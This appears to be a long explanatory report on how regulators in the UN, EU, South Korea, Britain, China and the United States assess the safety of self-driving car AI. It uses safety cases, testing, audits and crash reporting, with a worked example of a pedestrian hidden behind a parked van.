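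*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) distinguishes functional from structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows about the circuit. Functional understanding is enough to use the switch, but an electrician needs structural understanding to repair it.

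The need for repair is much greater in a fleet. Suppose a driver fails to brake in one in 1,000 scenes like the one with the van, and meets such a scene once a week. That driver will fail about once every 19 years. If 10,000 cars run software with the same fault and meet the scene equally often, the fleet will fail about ten times a week.

Running the same software in 10,000 cars doesn't make the average car more dangerous, since 10,000 human drivers who each failed as often would do just as much harm. But human drivers have different faults, whereas a bad update can give every car the same new fault on the same day. Shared software also makes explanations more useful. If engineers find the cause of a fault, they can correct all 10,000 cars, while explaining one person's mistake does little for anybody else's driving.

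This seems to me a good reason to expect more explanation from a developer than from a driver. It doesn't follow that the model must be interpretable from the start. A developer could release each update to a few cars first and investigate every failure with whatever tools find the cause, including those for inspecting an ordinary neural network.

Self-driving cars may also need a harder driving test than people do. Saripalli thinks so because an examiner can't assume a machine has instinct, reflexes or a wish to survive. A human learner who has never practised braking for a child chasing a ball will probably still do it.

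### What the industry asks for

In the United States, judging cars by their results has support from both industry and government. In January 2026, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked the public which old rules get in the way of "technology-neutral, performance-based standards" in its *Request for Comment on Vestigial Vehicle Safety Regulations* (2026). A technology-neutral rule sets out what a car must achieve and lets the maker decide how. A law requiring an interpretable planner would not be technology-neutral.

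Industry groups used similar language in response to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which asked for views on a draft international rule for self-driving cars. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) stressed the importance of "clear, technology-neutral regulatory frameworks". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the country, wants rules that define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. These groups have an obvious interest in limiting regulators' control over their members' designs. But AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who administer motor vehicle laws, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

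The Alliance warns that long reviews before release would delay "safety-improving technology". This is the same argument as in the example of the 600 injuries, and both assume that the cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

The Alliance is much less supportive of the specific results in the draft. It objects to requiring that a self-driving car not cause collisions, citing blocked sensors and the physics of stopping. It also objects to requiring that the car perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", because nobody has defined how to measure that. NHTSA has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for such standards don't yet exist. So the industry wants regulators to judge cars by results, but maintains that the most natural benchmark, a human driver, isn't ready to use. Until it is, the Alliance wants NHTSA to rely on a more general standard, the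 absence of unreasonable risk. Someone would still have to decide which risks are unreasonable, and on what evidence.

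## The case for opening the developer's safety evidence, and the UN rules built on it

One option is to require the developer to argue in writing that the car's remaining risks are reasonable, and to have an independent assessor look for flaws in the argument. The law would let the developer use any neural network, interpretable or not, as long as it stated how it expects the car to behave and handed over its evidence, including unfavorable test results. The evidence would be open to an assessor who can demand documents, but the public might never see it.

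Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is probably the best-known advocate of this approach. He led the writing of UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous vehicles that the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires developers to produce a safety case, which someone independent of the development team must assess. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each item or justify leaving it out. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, or tell developers which sensors or software to use.

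The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023), advising the UK's transport ministry on low-speed automated vehicles, said such a file should contain evidence about the vehicle and where it will operate, the developer's analysis of what could go wrong, its test results, and how the company manages safety. The developer must also explain why this evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Without that explanation, 10,000 successful stops in simulation prove little, because nobody has shown that the simulated pedestrians move like real ones or that the simulated streets include the dangerous kinds.

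### A safety case for the pedestrian behind the van

Suppose the car needs 0.3 seconds to detect a pedestrian and start braking, and then loses 8 metres per second of speed every second. These numbers are invented. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay and a is the braking rate. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car stops in 16.2 metres. At 40, it stops in 11.0. The developer therefore programs the car to slow to 40 beside parked vehicles, and makes this top claim: on dry city streets, the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. Five smaller claims support it.

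| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car slows to 40 km/h beside any parked vehicle that could hide a person | Speed logs from 5,000 passes on public roads | Logs of the car passing a row of delivery vans at 50 km/h because it took them for moving traffic |
| It starts braking within 0.3 seconds of the pedestrian coming into view | Track tests with a dummy, and replays of recorded street scenes | Night trials in which the car took 0.6 seconds to react to a dummy in dark clothing |
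| Once it brakes, it stops within 8 metres | Brake tests on dry asphalt | Longer stops by cars with worn tyres |
| The simulator reproduces these events accurately | 200 runs carried out both on the track and in simulation | Simulated cars that stop well short of where the real ones do |
| The company will find out if any of this stops being true | Near-miss records from the fleet, and a named manager who can ground it | A near miss that the company learned about only from a passenger's video |

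The night trials would seriously weaken this argument. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian 12 metres away whom it was supposed to avoid. The developer would have to slow the car further at night, or keep it off the road after dark until engineers had fixed the problem.

The comparison between track and simulator matters because most test runs will be simulated. According to guidance from the University of York, developers must validate a simulation's fidelity before relying heavily on its results or using them to justify less testing on real roads. The same guidance states that simulation suits known dangers better than unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

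Even if all five sub-claims hold, the car can't stop in time for someone who steps out 8 metres ahead, and would hit them at about 25 kilometres an hour. A human driver doing 50 who takes a second to react would hit them at full speed, so the developer could argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. But an assessor could reply that a careful human would also have slowed down beside the van, and that a car doing 30 would have stopped in 6.8 metres, before reaching the person. These calculations don't determine how slowly a car should pass parked vans, but the safety case at least records the developer's choice, so someone outside the company can object to it.

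Assessors can check these claims without understanding the neural network, although inspecting it could still supply evidence. The track tests would be weak evidence of safety if the network had learned to brake for the rig that pulls the dummy rather than for the dummy itself. Engineers could test for this by erasing the dummy from the recording, leaving the rig in, and seeing whether the car still brakes. Rudin and Caruana worried about this kind of hidden fault, and a good assessor could insist on looking for it without a law restricting which models developers may use.

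### The two UN rules and their legal status

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, has written two rules for self-driving vehicles on this model. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one of them took roughly ten years to finalise. There are two because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Both require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews it under the Regulation, while a designated assessor does so under the GTR, depending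 on the country.

WP.29 adopted the text of No. 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. That vote did not make the text binding. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The Regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them tell the Secretary-General that they disagree.

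As of early December 2026, No. 185 is still a draft. Unless enough countries object to block it by the end of January 2027, it will enter into force on the day of its adoption. It still won't apply in countries that have objected, or in those that have accepted it but given notice that they won't start applying it on that date. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* prematurely treats January 2027 as a settled deadline. Officials seem to expect the rule to pass, since a workshop on how to implement it first met on 15 October.

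WP.29 also adopted the GTR in June, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, but the GTR has no direct effect on carmakers. NHTSA explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin the process of incorporating some or all of a GTR into its own rules. A country that concludes it can't do so must tell WP.29 why in writing. The June vote therefore did not change American law.

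### What a manufacturer has to show

Under the draft UN regulation, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody has defined how to measure that driver. WP.29 responds in its draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, with no single approach presumed better than another. One company might time attentive people braking in a driving simulator, and another might calculate what an ideal driver would do. They could set different pass marks for the scene with the van, and each would have to defend its own.

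That is typical of the two rules. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the company's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring after release.

A safety management system is the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to find hazards and act on them. It determines, for instance, who reads a report on failed night trials and whether that person can delay a release. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have such a system, that it must cover the full life of the driving system, and that it must be audited. The audit is required because a safety case describes a car at one moment, while the company will keep changing the software.

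The manufacturer's safety case must combine results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Under the paragraphs of No. 185 quoted by Foretellix, the manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations and failures such as a broken sensor. It must also set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD stands for operational design domain). Assessors then check whether the combined results cover the foreseeable conditions well enough to support the claims.

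The paragraphs of No. 185 that Foretellix quotes imply that a large number of miles isn't enough by itself. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further and concludes that under No. 185 "miles driven is not evidence", but driving on real roads is one of the three required kinds of testing.

Coverage is hard to measure, though. Suppose the developer of our car tests three walking speeds, three levels of light and four kinds of parked vehicle. That makes 36 combinations, and a developer that tests all of them can report 100% coverage. If the assessor points out that some people come out from behind vans on scooters, the number of combinations doubles to 72 and coverage falls to 50%, although the car hasn't changed. The European Commission's draft explanation of this requirement, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), lists several things to consider,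 such as road environment and driving skills, but says that none of them can robustly document coverage alone. Researchers can't offer much more certainty. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a huge number of studies that remain fragmented and offer no unified approach to validation.

The guidance has also become less demanding about how many scenarios manufacturers test. A manufacturer should explain its choice of scenarios and the number it ran. But GlobalAutoRegs records that, in April 2026, the Commission's revised draft dropped its references to statistical methods for calculating sample size, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement. WP.29 could adopt the full guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

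Assessors can check the manufacturer's results by ordering their own tests. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) suggests that they choose scenarios after studying how the system works and what the manufacturer claims about it. In our example, an assessor who noticed that every dummy was adult-sized could ask for a test with a child-sized one. Tests may be run in simulation, but under the guidance they should then stay within what the software can simulate. If the simulator can't represent a child on a scooter, the assessor would have to ask for a track test to see how the car handles one.

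After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform in service and, as Shoosmiths notes, report safety-related incidents and system failures. Each vehicle must also carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which records safety-relevant data on what the driving system did.

### What the rules leave open about AI

None of the requirements that Inside Global Tech, Shoosmiths and Foretellix describe obliges a manufacturer to use an interpretable model or explain why a car made a particular decision. The closest requirement is a system description that assessors can study. Tesla or Wayve could describe how it trained its network and what limits the network's output, and still not know why the car braked beside the van. The two rules are consistent with Hinton and LeCun's position on which models to allow. But they go beyond a pure test of results, because they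 also require the manufacturer to justify its tests and open its procedures to audit.

France's expert had already raised the issue in 2022, telling a WP.29 working party that transparency was the basis for trust in AI and that it was important to be able to check such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers replied the next year that existing UN vehicle rules still worked for AI as the industry then used it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). In December 2025, the same associations asked for clarification of a statement about AI in the draft GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

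WP.29 now has an expert group on AI in vehicles generally. By April 2026, the group had catalogued 23 risks by stage of development, from specification to use on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They include "blackbox behaviour", poisoned training data, too few tests, and real-world conditions that gradually diverge from the training data. A list submitted by the carmakers and suppliers had 14 risks. For each risk, the catalogue cites standards that might help, among them ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. The group's reading list includes UL 4600. The catalogue is part of a draft reference document with examples of good practice for manufacturers and authorities. It is useful as a checklist, but listing black-box behaviour as a risk doesn't establish how much of it an approval authority should accept.

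In a paper of 2 October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the drafting group consider whether end-to-end models need their own requirements. Japan acknowledges that these models have advantages, such as responding flexibly to traffic and relying less on costly detailed maps. But it is concerned that people can see little of how such a model decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. If the car hit the pedestrian by the van, for example, engineers might rerun the recording through the network and get a different path.

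So far, the proposal only sets out a procedure in which the group would identify the issues, discuss them, and then consider amending the rules. It contains no requirement that a developer could pass or fail. A rule that applied only to end-to-end models would also be hard to reconcile with the group's draft terms of reference for its second phase of work, which require its proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral". The group could avoid this conflict by requiring manufacturers of every system, whatever its design, to be able to reproduce a recorded decision and identify what caused it. A modular system would probably pass more easily, but an end-to-end model with good diagnostic tools might pass too.

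The Netherlands made a very different proposal three weeks later. Manufacturers already need management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and the proposal would add one for AI. Auditors would examine how the company handles training data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. In the case of the van, they might ask where the training images of half-hidden pedestrians came from and who approved the latest version of the network, but they wouldn't ask why the network braked.

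One stated advantage of the Dutch plan is that it avoids AI test procedures for each product and repeat approval of every model update. That would suit developers who retrain their networks often, but it is also the part of the plan that most deserves suspicion, because retraining can change how a car behaves in scenes where nobody intended a change. In 2024, WP.29 recommended that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions without a return to certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The two positions are compatible only if someone can tell which updates are significant, which requires testing when the model is a neural network.

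Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The drafting group has listed end-to-end AI as a topic for its second phase, which officially starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The group must decide by consensus and deliver its draft amendments by January 2029.

### A document written to persuade

A safety case has an obvious weakness because the developer who writes it wants it to succeed. The developer picks the claims, metrics and targets, and its staff know which conclusion the company needs. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show how it could be unsafe.

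In an example from aviation, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as paperwork.

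The same could happen with self-driving cars, particularly where an auditor checks only that a procedure exists, not whether it works. A July 2026 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would delete "effective" from the phrase "effective communication channels" in the UN guidance on safety management systems. Another would no longer expect companies to actively develop their staff's competence through structured training, and would focus instead on whether training plans exist and are kept up. These edits may be meant only to tidy the text, but they would make it easier to pass an audit with well-organised paperwork.

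Defenders of safety cases have two main replies, the first of which is independent audit. An assessor with no stake in the launch can look for evidence that would defeat each claim, such as the night trials in the example, and can order further tests. This is an advantage over a company's own published safety report, which the company doesn't have to let outsiders check. But an independent assessor doesn't guarantee a sound review. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had failed to do the job properly.

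Independence can also be lacking within a company. In April 2026, the UK asked WP.29's AI group to expand the catalogue of risks to include a lack of independence between the people who develop an AI system and those who verify it. Assessors also need clear rules. In September, the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Assessors have to improvise where these gaps occur, and a manufacturer facing a refusal could exploit them.

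Access may be even harder when a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier. UK officials have looked at approving such systems separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every car that uses one. But they warn that information could be withheld and that it could be unclear who is legally responsible. In the US, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, raised a related concern, telling NHTSA that the GTR could put confidential business information at risk. This objection matters because an audit can only be as good as the documents the assessor sees.

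The other reply is to monitor the cars on the road, because a developer's claim about reaction times can be persuasive and still be false. Koopman recommends attaching a measurement and a threshold to the claims in a safety case, so that crossing the threshold shows the claim to be false. Suppose the developer claims that the car takes longer than 0.3 seconds to react in no more than one in 1,000 scenes like the one with the van. A fleet that meets 10,000 of them a week should produce no more than about ten slow reactions a week. If engineers count 40 week after week, they can tell that the claim is wrong before anyone has been hurt.

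Regulators are still working out which measurements to use. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two candidates, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both results are respectable, but they come from human driving, and the gap to the vehicle ahead does not account for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

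Monitoring in practice lags well behind the legal duty. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes an EU-funded project to build a monitoring system, calls in-use safety assessment "conceptual, not yet operational". Monitoring can also miss failures if it relies on the car's own perception software to determine when a pedestrian came into view. A pedestrian the software detected late may be logged as a quick reaction, and one it never detected won't be logged at all. To catch those cases, someone has to compare the log with the raw video or with reports from people outside the car.

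## What national and EU law asks for

UN Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet, so developers have to satisfy national or EU law. The EU, South Korea, Britain, China and the United States all have rules that cover self-driving cars, and California also requires its own permits. None of them requires an interpretable model. South Korea comes closest, with a duty to explain an AI system's results as far as technically possible.

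### What the EU requires before approval

A company that wants to sell driverless cars in the EU needs approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Level 3 cars, whose driver must be ready to take over, fall under an older UN rule, according to the European Union's list of vehicle safety requirements.

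Driverless cars have so far entered the market through a scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 as a step towards lifting that limit, starting with automated valet parking, but the limit still applies to robotaxis. The regulation caps self-parking cars at 30 kilometres an hour and requires them to avoid colliding with anyone crossing their path.

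The manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk, which the 2022 regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. The manufacturer sets its own targets for showing this. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take nearly two years to reach 10 million hours. An authority can't wait that long to approve the car, so it has to rely on tests and on the manufacturer's argument.

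Some of the tests have fixed pass marks, including one for a scene like the van example. At speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, a car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres an hour before impact. The car in the safety-case example, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, would need about 12 metres to slow to 30.

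The regulation doesn't specify how far away the hidden pedestrian should be, but it suggests the scenarios of Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, as guidance. It also requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians the car can't yet see. An authority could therefore object that the car should have slowed down before it reached the van.

A formula covers road users who move into the car's lane after being visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The car must avoid hitting them if the time left before the collision is longer than

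ρ + τ ÷ 2 + v ÷ (2β),

where v is the car's speed relative to theirs, ρ is its reaction time (0.1 seconds), τ is the time its brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds) and β is its braking rate (6 metres per second, every second). At 50 kilometres an hour, this comes to 1.41 seconds, or nearly 20 metres. Any kind of model can pass these tests, which is what Hinton and LeCun would want. But the manufacturer can't pass in simulation alone, because the authority must carry out or witness physical tests.

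### What an EU authority can find out about the model

The EU also requires the manufacturer to describe how its system works. A brief summary becomes part of the approval, and the authority receives a longer set of documents. The manufacturer keeps the most sensitive analysis but must let the authority inspect it, for example at its engineering offices. This confidential part includes the material that comes closest to explaining the car's decisions, the hazard analysis, which must cover the "decision making process" behind the car's driving.

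Three clauses come close to requiring an explanation. Under the first, the manufacturer must list every input to the system, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". This is easy for a wheel-speed sensor but hard for a network like Tesla's, which takes in 2 billion pieces of input. The manufacturer can comply with a sentence about what each camera is for if a camera counts as one variable, but no manufacturer could comply if every pixel does.

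Similar wording appears in older UN rules on electronic steering, so the drafters probably had simpler signals in mind. An authority could still use the clause to ask for tests that show how the car's behaviour changes when engineers block a camera or erase a pedestrian from the image.

Another clause requires evidence of how the manufacturer developed the system's logic. For a neural network, that could mean the training data, training rewards and test results. The manufacturer could supply all of this without knowing why the car braked beside the van.

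The remaining clause requires the authority to check that the argument behind the safety concept is "understandable and logical". A safety case can meet that standard even if the network itself is not understandable. The developer might argue that an independent emergency brake limits the harm from any mistake by the network. People could follow that argument and test the brake without interpreting the network.

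The regulation contains little about machine learning. It requires manufacturers to document how they process data if they use "continuous learning algorithms", meaning systems that keep learning while in use. But according to a description of automotive AI on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated systems don't keep learning on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new validation.

The regulation requires assessors to be competent in two standards on vehicle safety and able to make the link to cybersecurity, but it doesn't specifically require them to know about neural networks. This seems a more serious gap than the lack of an interpretability clause, since an authority's power to inspect a developer's analysis is of little use if its staff can't judge the analysis.

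The March 2026 amendment left these duties almost unchanged, but it widened the manufacturer's duty to make sure that its partners manage safety properly. That duty now covers any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system, including service providers. A carmaker that buys its driving model from another company must therefore make sure that company's safety procedures are adequate.

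### What the car records and the company reports in the EU

An approved car must log 17 kinds of event, such as a collision, the start of emergency braking, a system failure or a request to a remote operator. Each entry includes the date, time, place and software version, and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". Only the reason resembles an explanation, and "risk of collision" would probably be enough to meet the requirement.

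The time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time. Investigators therefore couldn't tell from the log whether the car took 0.3 or 0.6 seconds to react to the pedestrian. The list also leaves out the objects the car detected, the paths it forecast for them and the camera video. A manufacturer may record all of these, but this regulation doesn't require it to.

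Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of serious events, including any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help. They have a month to report certain other safety problems that they need to fix, such as the system driving outside its operational design domain. They must also report every year on how the cars have performed and whether this matches what the authority saw before approval. Authorities can ask for the data behind a report. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to publish the reports.

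### Why the AI Act has little direct effect on cars

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The rule does not cover driving networks, though they seem obviously high-risk. Article 2(2) exempts vehicles from most of the Act, including Article 13, because they have their own approval laws.

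The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised Article 2(2) of the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the exemption. The Act's rule for classifying high-risk systems still applies to products such as cars, along with some final provisions and a new article on testing. Article 13 doesn't apply directly, and neither does the right to an explanation of individual decisions, so a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi couldn't use the Act to find out why it failed to brake.

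The Act may still affect cars indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements include Article 13, so the Commission could add a transparency clause to the rules for driverless cars, but it doesn't have to copy Article 13. Even an exact copy would concern how people interpret the system's output, such as a planned path, and wouldn't require a model whose workings people can follow from camera input to braking.

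The July amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. It no longer covers AI used only for convenience or automation, without any safety role, but it still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A network that steers a car clearly meets that definition, even if its developer describes self-driving as automation.

Article 60a, the new article on testing, lets member states allow real-world trials of AI in vehicles and similar products to check whether it meets the Act's high-risk requirements. A country could use such a trial to find out what "sufficiently transparent" would mean for a driving network before the Commission writes a rule. But member states don't have to set up these trials, and a developer has little reason to volunteer for a test of a requirement that doesn't yet apply to it.

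### South Korea's duty to explain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Act's list of high-impact areas includes the main operation of means of transport. The science ministry has given driverless cars at Level 4 and above, which don't need a person ready to take over, as an example of high-impact AI. The case for including Level 3 cars is weaker because they still need a person to be available.

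A company that provides high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product relies on it. It must also manage risks, protect users, arrange for people to oversee the system, and keep documents showing what it has done. It must prepare and carry out a plan to explain, as far as technically feasible, the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them, and the training data in outline.

In the van scene, the result is that the car braked, and the main criterion might be that a pedestrian's predicted path crossed the car's. The developer of a modular system could get this from its logs. The developer of an end-to-end model might offer a heat map or a reasoning trace instead. The Act doesn't require the model to be interpretable, so it allows post-hoc explanations.

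The words "technically feasible" could weaken the duty considerably. If nobody can identify the main criteria behind a network's decision, the developer could argue that the law doesn't require it to identify them. Developers of the least interpretable models would then have the lightest duty, which is the opposite of what Rudin wants. The ministry could prevent this by setting a minimum requirement, such as a test of whether the car still brakes after engineers erase the pedestrian from the input.

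The duty to explain also doesn't include a test of whether the explanation is true. Rudin warned about this problem with legal rights to an explanation. A developer could give a fluent account of the braking that had nothing to do with its cause, and an official with no way to check it might accept it. Enforcement is light at first because the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

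Other laws cover crash data. South Korea requires self-driving cars to carry a recorder for automated driving data, and a committee investigates their accidents. A company can therefore face separate demands for a general explanation of its AI and for the record of a particular crash.

### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act leaves most of the detail to a later document, the Statement of Safety Principles. Those principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

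Self-driving cars could pass the first test by matching careful human drivers, but total injuries could still rise if the cars led people to take many more trips. Under the second test, ministers must consider the effect on everyone using the roads.

The principles aren't yet in force. The Department for Transport ran a call for evidence on them in the summer of 2025, and ministers must consult on them and put them before Parliament. The government plans to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. Until then, nobody can work out exactly what a developer will have to show.

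The Act does not require an explainable model, although ministers could address explanations in the principles or in the detailed authorisation rules. It is stronger on access to information. Each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and the rules can require that company to collect and share data. Officials can demand information and inspect premises. The government must also monitor how authorised cars perform and publish regular reports.

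A company can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding safety information it should have provided. The penalty is heavier if this causes death or serious injury. This addresses a weakness of safety cases, which is that the developer chooses the evidence. A manager who knows that the car reacted slowly in night trials has a personal reason not to leave those trials out of the application.

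### China's first binding standard

China published its first mandatory standard for self-driving cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and goods vehicles but not automatic parking. The standard replaces a 2024 version that was only a recommendation, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* from SESEC, a European standards office in China.

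Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that China had conditionally approved Level 3 cars for the road before it introduced the standard. The new standard sets the same minimum requirements for every manufacturer.

Under China's safety standard for autonomous driving systems, authorities will assess a manufacturer's safety case and run conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026), which described the standard in March, before its final publication. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) adds that manufacturers must improve how they assure safety throughout the product's life, and test in simulation, at test sites and on roads. This combination closely resembles the UN rules. TechNode also lists user notices and remote assistance among the subjects the standard covers.

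Some requirements specify what the car must do. If a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over and gets no response, it must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. It must turn on its hazard lights, and the driving system must stay off until someone restarts the vehicle. An inspector can check all of this by watching the car.

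None of the duties in these accounts concerns whether people can follow the model's reasoning, though the system description in the safety case might give an assessor some information about it, as in the EU. China also has a separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, which requires a data recorder for automated driving. A developer that sells in both China and the EU will therefore have to prepare similar kinds of evidence, but neither requires an interpretable model.

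### The United States before a crash

Under US self-certification, NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The federal safety standards cover equipment and crash protection, but none tests how an automated driving system drives.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as others, according to the law firm Covington (2026). But NHTSA calls whether a car brakes appropriately in a particular situation "an independent question", so a car could meet the standard and still not brake for the pedestrian by the van.

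Federal law sets more requirements for a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel and pedals, because some safety standards are based on the assumption that a human driver needs them. Zoox, which builds robotaxis without these controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards so it could charge for rides. NHTSA generally has to find that such an exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. It is rather odd that removing the pedals prompts a safety review before the service starts but putting new driving software in a car with pedals doesn't.

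The Biden administration proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would submit to independent assessment, but NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Covington, industry comments suggested that few companies would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. Both objections suggest that a developer with something to hide would have stayed out.

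On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its safety guidance, which dates from 2017 and was last supplemented in 2020. Guidance can encourage companies to explain their safety work, but it can't compel them to.

The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) would go further by bringing into federal law the kind of safety case that the EU and China assess. Covington reports that the bill would also direct NHTSA to write safety rules for self-driving cars, and in mid-2026 the firm listed it among the bills that Congress was still considering. The bill's value would depend partly on who reads the safety case and when, since an authority that first reads it after a crash can establish that night trials were missing but can no longer ask for them before launch.

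### What companies must report after a crash in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the main federal source of information, requires companies to report crashes. The current version, in effect since June 2025, applies if the ADS was driving at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

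The form covers facts such as speed, weather, injuries and the course of events, but it doesn't require the company to identify what caused the model's decision. The order also covers serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), so anyone using the data has to separate these from crashes involving self-driving cars.

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company testing self-driving cars in Texas, after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents. Covington quotes the agency's concern about the system's "competence" at changing lanes and responding to vehicles ahead and to objects that partly block the lane. NHTSA could see this pattern in the reports and video without an interpretable model, but it would need Avride's internal data to learn whether the perception or the planning was at fault.

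Covington, a law firm whose clients include the companies that file the reports, calls the 2025 changes to the order modest and says they generally reduced the burden on companies. It also says the agency still reads the reports and acts on them, and the Avride case supports this.

### California's permits

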